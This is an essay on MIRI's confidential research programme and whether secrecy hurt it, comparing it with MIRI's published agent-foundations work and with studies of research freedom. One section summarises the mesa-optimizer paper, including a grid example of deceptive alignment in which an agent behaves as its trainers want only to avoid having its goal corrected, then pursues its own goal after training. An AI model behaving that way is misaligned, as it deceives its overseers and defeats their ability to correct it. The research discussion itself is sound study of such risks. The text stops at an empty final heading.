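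Under the confidentiality rule Kwa described, the team could release Soares's ideas only with his approval, while members could share their own ideas as they saw fit. But the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought, so almost all of the team's ideas owed something to him. For example, if he suggested a new way of looking at goals and someone used it a month later to find a flaw in a published proposal, that person might have to reveal Soares's idea to explain their own discovery. Kwa said that before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it had come from, and that this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

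Soares also withheld most of his specific ideas from the team because he thought they were close to insights about capabilities. According to Kwa, he reasoned that good researchers could manage without the ideas, and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thought the project would probably have gone better with full access, but he wasn't sure.

Soares remembered a looser arrangement. In a comment under the discussion, he said that his agreement was with Hebbar, and that the others owed confidentiality to Hebbar and his best judgement, not to Soares. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected his own account, saying that Soares had insisted on confidentiality in only a couple of cases, but that the team had preferred to ask him because he saw the risks differently.

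The team may therefore have been stricter than Soares wanted. He had written in 2019 that MIRI's policy was not supposed to make researchers jump through hoops, but these researchers seem to have imposed restrictions on themselves. This is still a drawback of confidentiality, because people who don't know exactly where a limit is tend to stay well away from it.

### What the team missed

Kwa thought the team had shared too little. Near the end of the project, they talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the closed programme and was by then at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems with the research, and with the team's idea of how it would help, that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. The most important problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect many easy discoveries.

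A team that works alone has trouble noticing this kind of problem, because noticing it requires knowing what everyone else has already tried. Kwa had joined partly in the hope that Soares understood ways alignment could fail that other researchers were neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, a separate group, turned out to be thinking about them already.

Confidentiality does not explain everything the team missed, because it could have read other people's papers without revealing any secrets. Some of its work concerned symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs follow explicit rules of reasoning. The team wrote a program from scratch to check whether a logical formula can be true, but read only a few papers and did not look much at neighbouring fields. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agreed that the team had sometimes neglected earlier work, although he had also wasted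 time on papers that turned out to be irrelevant.

Gillen gave an example of how the research typically went. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. An agent that values diamonds, for instance, should still value the same things after learning that diamonds are made of carbon atoms. He represented the agent's knowledge as a Bayes net, a diagram of how the probability of each fact depends on others, so that the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version without changing its goal.

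Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to collect evidence. To fix this, they had to let the agent model its own future planning, which introduced further problems. Gillen gained more respect for MIRI's older, published work on logical induction and on how an agent can reason about its successors, because he had run into the problems that motivated it. He said the exercise helped him think more clearly but produced no insight that was new to other people. That is quite a good result for training, since students often learn a subject by rediscovering parts of it.

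### How dangerous the ideas were

The team believed Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking that was useful both for alignment and for building more capable AI. It stayed quiet because it feared that discussing its work with other alignment researchers might spread this way of thinking through the field and to OpenAI.

A LessWrong reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe and asked for evidence. Kwa replied with a rough calculation, guessing that the way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a 2.25% or 7.5% chance that the ideas would both be useful and spread. Earlier in the project, Kwa had been more confident in some of the methods and would have given them a 45% chance of being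 useful.

| Kwa's view | Chance the ideas are useful | Chance of danger if careful | Chance of danger if talking widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the project | 15% | about 2% | 7.5% |
| Earlier | 45% | about 7% | 22.5% |

Kwa concluded that the danger was unlikely but not extraordinary, given that MIRI had already invented things like logical induction. He added that even a small risk could matter, because an inexperienced team might have very little chance of a major success, but sharing its ideas would be risky whether or not it succeeded. The project could then easily do more harm than good.

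To decide how much to share, the team needed to know how much danger talking would add. On Kwa's later figures, talking widely adds about five percentage points, and on his earlier ones about sixteen. Either would be a good reason for restraint if the result was to bring dangerous AI closer. But a single conversation with someone like Shlegeris would have added much less than talking to lots of people and, by Kwa's own account, could have saved him months. His estimate supports being careful about open discussion, but not going without outside critics for most of a year.

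Kwa stressed that all the numbers were very rough. They also leave out how much the ideas would have sped up AI if they had spread, and how much better the research would have been with more feedback.

Soares thought he might be able to speed up AI capabilities if he put his mind to it. He distinguished this from being confident that any particular idea worked, adding that most ideas don't, and he did not claim to know that his ideas were dangerous.

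Kwa suggested that a team like his could work in public until it began to get impressive results, and only then go private. A reader objected that information doesn't work like that, presumably because early results can already contain the important clue. Kwa answered that machine-learning researchers do not work out everything the available information implies, so withholding the first impressive paper would still make a big difference. This seems right about most specific results but less convincing for a general way of thinking, which could spread well before anyone had an impressive result. Kwa admitted that this case was harder.

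### How Kwa's colleagues saw it

Gillen thought the confidentiality requirements were basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he found Soares's guidance on how to do research incredibly valuable. But he said that by the standard of solving any part of alignment, "the project was a failure". He estimated that communication problems between Soares and the team had made the project take about twice as long.

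Barnett placed himself somewhere between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of progress, but he had become much better at seeing why an alignment proposal would fail, and he doubted that anyone could learn this just by reading what MIRI had published. He was also much less pessimistic than MIRI about explaining things to other alignment researchers. He thought that if you are right about something, you should be able to convince people by talking to them. He was already considering giving up technical work for communication and politics, and the following year he helped start MIRI's technical governance team.

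Some of the disagreement may come from when each person was there. Barnett felt that the team did not understand what Soares wanted from it until around June 2023. Kwa worked full time until March and quarter time after that, so he spent most of his hours on the more confused part of the project. Gillen arrived shortly before the project improved. Their temperaments also differed. Kwa wanted well-defined computer science problems, while Gillen enjoyed turning vague confusions into concrete questions.

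Nobody in the discussion thought confidentiality was the main reason the project failed. Kwa mostly blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

The team was largely free from ordinary publication pressure because nobody had to produce a paper, but its members still had to think about how their work would look to someone else. Barnett said they often lost several months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Kwa once asked Soares which side projects he would approve of and spent parts of several months on two of them. When Kwa went back for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either project and had only thought they might be worthwhile if Kwa was excited about them.

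A mentor who understands the problem is a much better audience than a conference committee that doesn't. But researchers can send a rejected paper to another conference, while nobody except Soares was in a position to judge this team's work. Confidentiality made the team depend more on his judgement, and he was away for five weeks out of six.

### Secrecy between colleagues in 2017

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described her early research there as extending interesting conversations into rigorous mathematics, and considered it some of the best work she had done.

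According to Taylor, this changed after early 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues began working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

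This would have made it harder for researchers to notice connections that the executive missed. When Soares described the closed programme's progress in 2019, one of his examples was realising that the same branch of mathematics suited three seemingly different problems, which someone could only realise if they knew about all three.

Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. She was told that serious discussion of the subject would make advanced AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work elsewhere and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. MIRI has since published its own researchers' forecasts, though by then many people were already discussing the question.

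Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in a few places. His examples concerned what he had said about plans for using AI safely. He neither confirmed nor denied the rule against asking colleagues about their work, and said he did not want to go through old conversations in detail.

Other readers argued about the rule itself. One pointed out that people who work on classified government projects routinely follow stricter rules and may not even be able to admit that a project exists. Another had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than working out what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule she described was mandatory. She also argued that it protected almost nothing, because it hid only who had a secret project, and nobody could work out how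 to build AI from that. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying what it was.

This is a strong objection. The rule had apparently kept Taylor from learning even which of her colleagues were involved. Their names might have helped people who knew their skills guess the project's subject, but MIRI soon gave strangers much better clues. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent and wrote much of its code in Haskell.

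Taylor was recalling events from four years earlier, in a post that criticised MIRI on many other grounds, so not every detail may be reliable. But her account fits Soares's 2018 complaint about safety checks before any talk with colleagues. If the new policy ended those checks, it may have given researchers more freedom inside MIRI than they had in 2017, while cutting them off further from people outside. It is unclear whether the rule against asking survived the change.

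### Staff of the closed programme

Some barriers between colleagues may have remained. Someone who helped run the discussion with Kwa's team said he had heard complaints from past MIRI employees. He compared their situation to the Manhattan Project, where the general in charge wanted to divide the work so that nobody with one piece could give away the whole. An engineer at MIRI might have had to build a component without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard this from former employees too, though his own team worked differently.

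These complaints are second-hand and undated, so they may not all concern the closed programme. If they do, they describe a serious handicap, because an engineer who didn't know what the code was for could not judge whether it was useful for alignment.

Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer, described a role that depended less on secrets. He wrote that he had absorbed MIRI's goals and looked for obstacles to its work that he could remove from the surrounding research.

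The best first-hand source is *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a post inviting EA Forum readers to ask Shlegeris anything. He wrote it in November 2019, while the programme was at full strength. He spent about half his time on technical work, mostly MIRI's private research, and the other half on recruitment and outreach. He interviewed engineers, taught at MIRI's workshops and had led a road trip to meet readers of a popular blog. He was giving his own views and did not plan to show his answers to anyone else at MIRI before posting them.

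So confidentiality did not cut him off from other people, and he seems to have felt fairly free to speak. But he described the private research only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. He warned that he could not answer many questions, but said that was his problem and readers should ask anyway.

Readers argued at great length about MIRI's published decision theory. Shlegeris defended it, but guessed that one philosopher's complaint about how MIRI had treated earlier work was completely legitimate. Those readers could not criticise the unpublished research in this way, however willing Shlegeris was to talk to them.

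Around the same time, someone at LessWrong warned in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that people who accept even one wrong secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, because they fear letting something slip and can't give the true reasons for their beliefs. Shlegeris evidently still thought talking to outsiders was worth the effort, at least on other subjects.

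Shlegeris left MIRI and helped to start Redwood Research, which published its work. He and Greenblatt discuss Redwood's history at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, but they mention the closed programme only briefly. Shlegeris says that MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big thing he had been working on there. He doesn't say whether secrecy had helped or harmed the work.

Shlegeris says much more about the pressures at Redwood. In its first project, in 2021, Redwood tried to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that described an injury. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and he felt a lot of pressure to make Redwood look strong and competent. The first version of the project's paper made the results sound better than they were. Other people objected, and Redwood published a correction with more cautious conclusions.

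This is close to what MIRI had hoped to avoid, since the need to impress outsiders distorted how researchers presented their work. But those outsiders also noticed the distortion, and Redwood corrected it. Only colleagues could have noticed if someone on MIRI's closed programme had been too optimistic about a result.

Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have published something sooner, with a lower standard for success, and should have started with a project of about a month so that it could learn from its mistakes without losing much time. He does not wish that Redwood had kept the project private. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt attributes many of Redwood's later mistakes to poor judgement about which research to prioritise and when to give up. Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood now favours manageable projects too much and tries too few ambitious ones.

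## Whether MIRI's published research did better in the same years

MIRI kept publishing some research while the closed programme ran. The published work is the nearest thing to a comparison group, because it came from the same organisation under the same leaders. If it went much better than the closed programme, secrecy would be a more plausible contributor to the failure.

### What MIRI published

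Most of the published work was in agent foundations. MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski completed *Embedded Agency* in 2018, and MIRI (2018) announced the full series in the same newsletter as the nondisclosure policy. MIRI adopted the series as its main introduction to the subject, though *Embedded Agency* describes open problems more than it solves them.

In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, which describe mathematically the different ways to divide a situation into an agent and its environment. A driver and a car can count as one agent, for example, or the car can count as part of the driver's environment. Researchers usually assume one division from the start and give the agent a fixed channel through which it receives information and acts, whereas Cartesian frames do not assume a particular division.

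Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing on infra-Bayesianism the same year. A Bayesian reasoner divides its confidence among several hypotheses and shifts it towards those that fit the evidence. This works best if one of the hypotheses is true, but an agent that is much smaller than the world cannot hold a complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory of good reasoning for such agents. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of 2020.

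Little of this research went to journals. Exceptions included the decision theory paper that a leading philosophy journal had accepted by late 2019 and a paper by Kosoy and Appel on approximation, published in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020.

Another result, from 2019, gave the field a new way to describe a danger, and one from 2021 is a good example of what MIRI's mathematics could do.

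### A goal that nobody chose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training might produce an AI system with a goal of its own. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, joined MIRI's staff later that year.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for settings of a neural network that score well in training. The resulting network is usually more like the bottle cap. But on some tasks a network that makes plans will score better than one that doesn't, so gradient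 descent may produce a network that is also an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

Programmers choose the objective that gradient descent uses in training, but not the network's own objective, which only has to lead to good scores. Suppose they train an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. If later mazes have blue doors, the second agent may skilfully find its way to some other red object. The paper's term for making the network's objective agree with the training objective is inner alignment.

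The authors also gave reasons why training might favour a substitute for the intended goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

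The most worrying possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment. In a simple example, an agent crosses a small grid five times. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as many times as possible over all five runs. The trainers can correct it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave its goal alone and it can go to B on the other three. An agent that understands this will do what its trainers want until training ends.

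This example shows that such an agent would have a reason to deceive its trainers, but not that training will produce one. In the example, the agent already has the wrong goal, cares about later runs, knows how training works and expects it to end. Hubinger and colleagues did not test any of this experimentally, and wrote that the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

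The paper has clearly influenced how researchers talk. Earlier writers had called such systems "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues found that term misleading and hoped to replace it, and their own term caught on. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "assume no mesaoptimisers" among the assumptions behind one line of experimental work, in which researchers steer a language model by changing its internal activity without retraining it. The research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the emergence of "a hidden optimiser" as one reason a model that did well in training might later act unsafely.

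Researchers therefore use the paper's ideas to describe how their own methods could fail. This is useful, but weaker evidence of progress than an experiment that confirmed one of the paper's predictions. The institute's wording might also come partly from the older discussions of daemons.

### Which coin came first

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, addressed a more abstract question: how could a reasoner work out the order of events from statistics alone? Suppose you have a long record of two coins, one on the left and one on the right, but do not know which landed first. The record looks like this (the numbers are invented):

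| Left coin | Right coin | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 63% |
| Heads | Tails | 7% |
| Tails | Heads | 3% |
| Tails | Tails | 27% |

You can ask several questions about each entry, such as how the left or right coin landed, and whether the two match. Mathematically, each question is a partition, because it sorts the four possible outcomes into groups that don't overlap.

A factorization is a set of questions, each with more than one possible answer, for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome. The left coin and the right coin form a factorization. So do the left coin and the match. For example, if the left coin is heads and the coins match, both must be heads. The right coin and the match form a third. The only other factorization is the single question "which of the four outcomes happened?" A finite factored set is a finite set of outcomes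 together with one of its factorizations.

The questions in the chosen factorization are called factors, and Garrabrant treats them as independent and as together determining the answer to every other question. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors you need to know to answer it. If the factors are the left coin and whether the coins match, the history of the right coin contains both. One question comes before another if its history is part of the other's history. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor.

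Garrabrant's main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. He also proves a more general version for cases where the answer to a third question is known.

In the record above, the coins match 90% of the time whether the left coin is heads (63 out of 70) or tails (27 out of 30), so matching is independent of the left coin. It isn't independent of the right coin, since the coins match about 95% of the time when the right coin is heads and about 79% when it is tails.

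If the independence is not a coincidence, the left coin and the match share no factors. The right coin and the match together determine the left coin, so every factor in the left coin's history must be in the history of the right coin or of the match. None are in the match's history, so they are all in the right coin's history. By the same reasoning, the right coin's history also contains the match's whole history, which has at least one factor because the coins sometimes match and sometimes don't. The left coin's history lacks that factor, so the left coin came strictly before the right one.

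This fits a simple story in which somebody flips a biased coin on the left and then sets the right coin to copy it, making a mistake one time in ten. But Garrabrant's proof covers every model that fits the two facts about matching, including models with factors that nobody recorded.

The argument depends on the assumption about coincidences. If the left coin were fair, the four shares would be 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, and whether the coins match would be independent of each coin. The same argument would then put each coin strictly before the other, which is impossible. Real data would also be a problem, because measured frequencies are almost never exactly independent.

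Judea Pearl's earlier methods for inferring causes from statistics start from a given list of variables. In their standard form, they also lack tools for variables that determine one another, as the two coins determine the match. Garrabrant wanted to assume less, so that a reasoner could work out for itself which variables to consider. His basic definition seems to have been new. To his surprise, the main online encyclopedia of number sequences had no entry for the number of ways to factorize a set, and he had one added in April 2021.

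### What counts as progress

Garrabrant's theorem is a clear result that anyone can check and use. The published work did much better as mathematics than the closed programme, whose only known theorem was Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling problem.

The published research also seems to have had more influence. Duncan Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He thought it had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Sabien works for MIRI, but in the same comment he said its research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

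Two commenters on *What just happened?* were more critical. One had the impression that not much had come out of agent foundations. The other, who had supplied the main result of an early paper in the field, still loved the subject and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", but saw little connection between it and aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. This second judgement deserves some weight because the commenter had good reason to think well of the work.

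Richard Ngo defended the field in the same discussion. He argued that before Newton, people might have thought physics was too complicated for a theory as simple as F = ma, and that before Darwin, they might have thought the same about life. It is hard to tell whether a subject is messy or only looks messy because nobody understands it yet. Ngo granted that some subjects have stayed messy.

The most detailed dispute concerned experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his work, since the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. An anonymous reader replied that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are a huge number of similar-looking ones that don't, and researchers need evidence to tell them apart. The reader suggested that researchers could test a theory of agency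 on humans or current AI systems, and saw no reason to expect a theory that predicts nothing about either to fit the first dangerous AI.

Another reader, aysja, answered that many basic concepts in science came from thinking rather than experiments, including Turing machines and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity. Most experiments also lead nowhere, aysja added, and the value of the successes matters as well as their rarity. The critic replied that these theories succeeded only because scientists later tested them and threw out the wrong ones.

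The critic seems right that tests are missing, at least for the work described here. One test would be to run Garrabrant's method on data where the order of events is already known and count how often it gets the order right. His 2021 paper contains theorems and idealised examples, which cannot show how well the method would work on a real system. The theory may still be right, but a good concept may take a long time to find a use, and MIRI did not think it had a long time.

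Some people who work on agent foundations accept much of this. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that agent foundations research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that in his opinion the same is true of most AI safety work. He considers efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence generally more important.

If progress means a step towards aligning real systems, the published work made only a little more progress than the closed programme. *Risks from Learned Optimization* probably comes closest, since it helped people recognise a way training could go wrong, but it did not give them a reliable way to prevent it.

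### Where the researchers went

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. It praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

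Soares had given much the same reason for scaling back the closed programme in 2020. MIRI's leaders kept the agent foundations team for three and a half years longer, but perhaps only because it cost less. They eventually judged that neither kind of research was likely to matter soon enough.

Garrabrant, Demski and their former colleague Sam Eisenstat reunited in 2026 at Resolution, a new nonprofit that also includes Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to study concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. Resolution is betting that theory, with a lot of help from AI, can make people more confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe.

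Money for this kind of work is now much less scarce. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant pays for all of Resolution's research, so it doesn't show what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, thinks of agent foundations alone. Resolution's argument also rests partly on AI systems' new ability to make real progress on theory themselves.

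### How fair the comparison is

The closed programme had a much harder target. A team that wants to replace gradient descent has to build something that works, and may have little to show until then, whereas a theorist defining a concept can succeed by writing a good definition and proving something about it.

The two kinds of research also had different people and different management. The closed programme employed many engineers on a project that Soares and Yudkowsky led. MIRI (2019) told donors that its mathematical research followed the views and tastes of individual researchers, who did not have to agree about the problem. If the published work went better, this freedom might be as good an explanation as openness. Some of the published authors, such as Kosoy, a research associate, weren't on MIRI's staff.

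In its 2020 update, MIRI called its published work "unrepresentative of our research as a whole" and said that it had kept most of its other research private too. A fair comparison would include this private theoretical work, but outsiders know almost nothing about it. If MIRI's researchers tried ten ideas in private and wrote up only the two that worked, readers wouldn't know about the eight that failed.

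Selection could also have worked the other way. MIRI was most reluctant to release ideas that might help people build more capable AI, and those could have included its most powerful results. But MIRI's leaders could see all the private work, and they were disappointed with their recent progress overall, so they probably weren't hiding a great success.

Even a fair comparison would not show that publication pressure is good for research, because Garrabrant and Kosoy were nearly as free from ordinary publication pressure as the staff of the closed programme. They did not need to please a journal or meet a conference deadline. They mostly posted their work online when they thought it was ready, for readers who already cared about the subject. Unlike the closed programme's staff, they let outsiders read what they wrote.

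*Risks from Learned Optimization* is a good example of what such readers can add. Hubinger and colleagues thank 13 people by name, most of them from outside MIRI, for comments on drafts. They also credit Paul Christiano with the distinction between a network that adopts the intended goal and one that only understands it. Their account of deceptive alignment depends on this distinction, because a deceptive agent knows what its trainers want but pursues something else. Researchers who could not share their work with Christiano would have had to find the distinction without his help.

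Demski did both secret and public research at MIRI, so his opinion is especially useful. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he writes that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression is that this "slows down the research significantly". Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Demski is only one person, and he had recently lost his job at MIRI, but he still thought some research should be secret. He planned to write more on LessWrong, hold some of his research calls in public, and "perhaps" write academic papers.

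## How much one failed programme can show, and what other cases add

Abram Demski could compare secret and public research at MIRI from the inside, but outsiders have to reason mainly from the secret programme's failure. Two calculations with invented numbers show how little they can learn about working conditions from one failure on a very hard problem.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that freedom from publishing helps research, and that otherwise it makes no difference. Suppose also that a programme like MIRI's has a 10% chance of success if freedom helps and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If 100 such programmes ran in a world where freedom helps and 100 in a world where it doesn't, 90 and 95 would fail, respectively. So 90 of the 185 failures, or 49%, would happen where freedom helps. Learning that one programme failed should therefore lower your confidence that freedom helps from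 50% to 49%.

If the problem were easier, the chance of success might be 60% if freedom helps and 20% if it doesn't. Out of 100 programmes in each case, 40 would fail in the first and 80 in the second, so one failure should lower your confidence that freedom helps from 50% to 33%.

| Invented case | Chance of success if freedom helps | Chance if it makes no difference | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
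|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard problem | 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| Easier problem | 60% | 20% | 33% | 75% |

One failure would be weak evidence even if freedom had a large effect. If freedom made success ten times as likely, raising the chance from 1% to 10%, a failure would lower your confidence only from 50% to about 48%, because the programme would probably have failed anyway. With the 10% and 5% figures, it would take about 13 independent failures to lower your confidence as much as one failure does in the easier case.

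The programme's failure gives just as little support to the view that secrecy harmed it. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that working in private had halved the chance of success, from 5% to 2.5%, would be about 51% confident after the failure.

MIRI wanted a general replacement for gradient descent, so its problem was probably closer to the very hard case, although in 2018 Nate Soares sounded as if he put the chance of success above 10%. Outsiders would learn more from a study of many researchers with different degrees of freedom from publication pressure, in a field where successes are frequent enough to be counted.

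### Scientists with longer horizons

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, came fairly close to this in the life sciences. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. The institute funds selected scientists for many years without tying them to a specific project. Its first review of a new investigator is lenient, and its second depends much more on results. Investigators who lose their place get two more years of money while they look for other support. The NIH funds more specific projects and is less forgiving when a grant comes up for renewal.

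The study covered 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Before their appointments, the Hughes scientists already had on average 2.3 times as many papers among the most cited 1% as the prize winners. To make the groups more alike, the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes appointees in characteristics such as earlier NIH funding, career age and the number of high-impact papers they had written as head of a laboratory. They then compared how each group's output changed.

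The blog Nintil reviews the study in detail and gives its main estimates. After their appointments, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues regard the flops as important evidence. If the institute had only been good at spotting future stars, its scientists should have had more hits but not more flops, whereas scientists who take bigger risks should have more of both. But these scientists also published 39% more papers in total, and flops made up roughly the same share of their work as before, so higher output alone could explain the extra flops. The extra hits are harder to explain this way because hits increased much more than papers did.

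Nintil's main objection is that the weighting may not have made the groups comparable. The institute interviewed candidates and could notice things that publication records don't show. The variables in the study explain only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. Nintil compares this to choosing 100 investment funds with excellent results over five years. Some of the managers are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same at the time, and the lucky ones later fall back. If the institute could tell skill from luck, its scientists would have outperformed the comparison group even if the money and freedom had done nothing.

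The comparison group produced fewer top papers in later years, as this explanation would predict. A different statistical method, which Azoulay and colleagues thought less vulnerable to trends already under way, gives a 43% increase in top papers. That would still be a large benefit, but less than half the headline figure. One of the study's measures of novelty is also weak. The Hughes scientists' papers used newer keywords, but by one estimate they were only about ten days newer.

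Nintil found more than 400 citations of the study and no serious attempt to challenge it. The closest thing to a second test is an evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of generous funding for a broad direction of research. For the evaluation, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 and by several comparison groups. The winners did about as well as Hughes investigators, and better than finalists who had missed the award and similar scientists on ordinary grants.

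Here too, the winners started with slightly stronger records than the finalists. The awards were also expensive, and the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary NIH grants would have produced about twice as many papers. An earlier report on the award found that about 80% of unsuccessful applicants still did at least part of their proposed research, using other grants or working without funding. Apparently, many scientists with an unusual idea can pursue at least part of it under the normal system.

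The Hughes scientists published throughout, and the study measured their success by their papers. They faced somewhat less pressure over which problems to choose and how to justify their work to funders, but they still had to write up their results. The study therefore supports giving researchers several years before judging them, but it doesn't address whether they should also keep their results secret.

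It also does not show what several years of freedom would do for a group like MIRI's. The Hughes scientists had already shown that they could run a laboratory and make discoveries. Each ran a separate laboratory, so the institute could do very well even if only a few of them had great successes, whereas MIRI had put much of its effort into one programme.

### Why exploration needs feedback

The theory behind the Hughes study comes from Manso, one of its authors. His *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models an employer who wants a worker to try something new. The worker has two attempts at a task, each ending in success or failure, and can use an old method or a new one. Everyone knows how often the old method works. The new one is less likely to work on the first attempt, but if it does, the worker has good reason to think it is better than the old one.

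Suppose the old method works half the time. The new one has a 50% chance of being good, which means it works 80% of the time, and a 50% chance of being useless, which means it never works, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 40%. A worker who uses the old method twice gets one success on average.

A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it works, and otherwise goes back to the old one. The expected number of successes is 0.4 from the first attempt, plus 0.4 × 0.8 from continuing with a method that worked, plus 0.6 × 0.5 from going back after a failure. The total is 1.02, compared with 1.00 from using the old method twice. In general, let *p* be the old method's chance of success and *d* the amount by which the new method's chance would exceed *p* after one success. Exploring is worthwhile if the new method's chance on the first attempt is at least *p*/(1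 + *d*), which is about 38% here. With more attempts, the worker could use a good new method for longer, so methods with worse odds would be worth trying.

If the employer can see only the results and not which method the worker uses, paying for success on the first attempt encourages the worker to use the old method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The employer does better to pay for two successes in a row, which an explorer achieves 32% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who uses the old method twice. If the new method is riskier still, the best contract may also pay for failing at first, because an early failure is then the clearest sign that the worker tried something new. Employers also have to commit to these terms in advance. Manso shows that a series of short contracts always makes exploration more expensive and sometimes makes it impossible to encourage.

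Feedback matters because the worker needs to know whether to continue. Manso considers a case where the employer can tell how the first attempt went but the worker can't, much as an investor may understand the market for a product better than the engineer who designs it. Without feedback, the worker in the example would average 0.8 successes by using the new method twice, or 0.9 by using it once and then switching. Using the old method twice averages one success, so exploring is no longer worthwhile. Manso proves that employers in this position must give feedback if they want exploration. They do better to withhold it for routine work.

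A closed group could meet this condition, because the feedback can be completely private as long as it comes from someone who can judge the work. But at MIRI, the main people who could tell the engineers whether their work was useful for alignment were the leaders whose ideas they were testing. MIRI protected its researchers from early judgement, in line with Manso's model, but through a policy that it expected to reduce scientific feedback.

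In the model, everyone eventually finds out whether each attempt succeeded, but alignment researchers may not find out whether a method works on a superintelligent system until someone has built one. Better feedback from outsiders would therefore have solved only part of MIRI's problem.

Ederer and Manso tested some of the theory in a laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, using a task that let people explore or keep to what they knew. Participants innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they received a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The comparison with a fixed wage suggests that people explore best when they expect someone to judge their results eventually. The Hughes institute's lenient first review and stricter second one follow much the same pattern. MIRI's staff had stronger reasons to succeed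 than money, though, so they may not have needed the reward.

Other models support being less patient with slow projects. Nintil describes one by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that don't soon show promise. Nintil objects that scientists decide what to propose partly by how long they expect the funding to last. If they know a funder will stop slow projects early, they may never propose the ambitious ones. MIRI's defenders have the same worry about publication pressure, but neither the model nor the objection shows how large the effect is.

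### Conjecture

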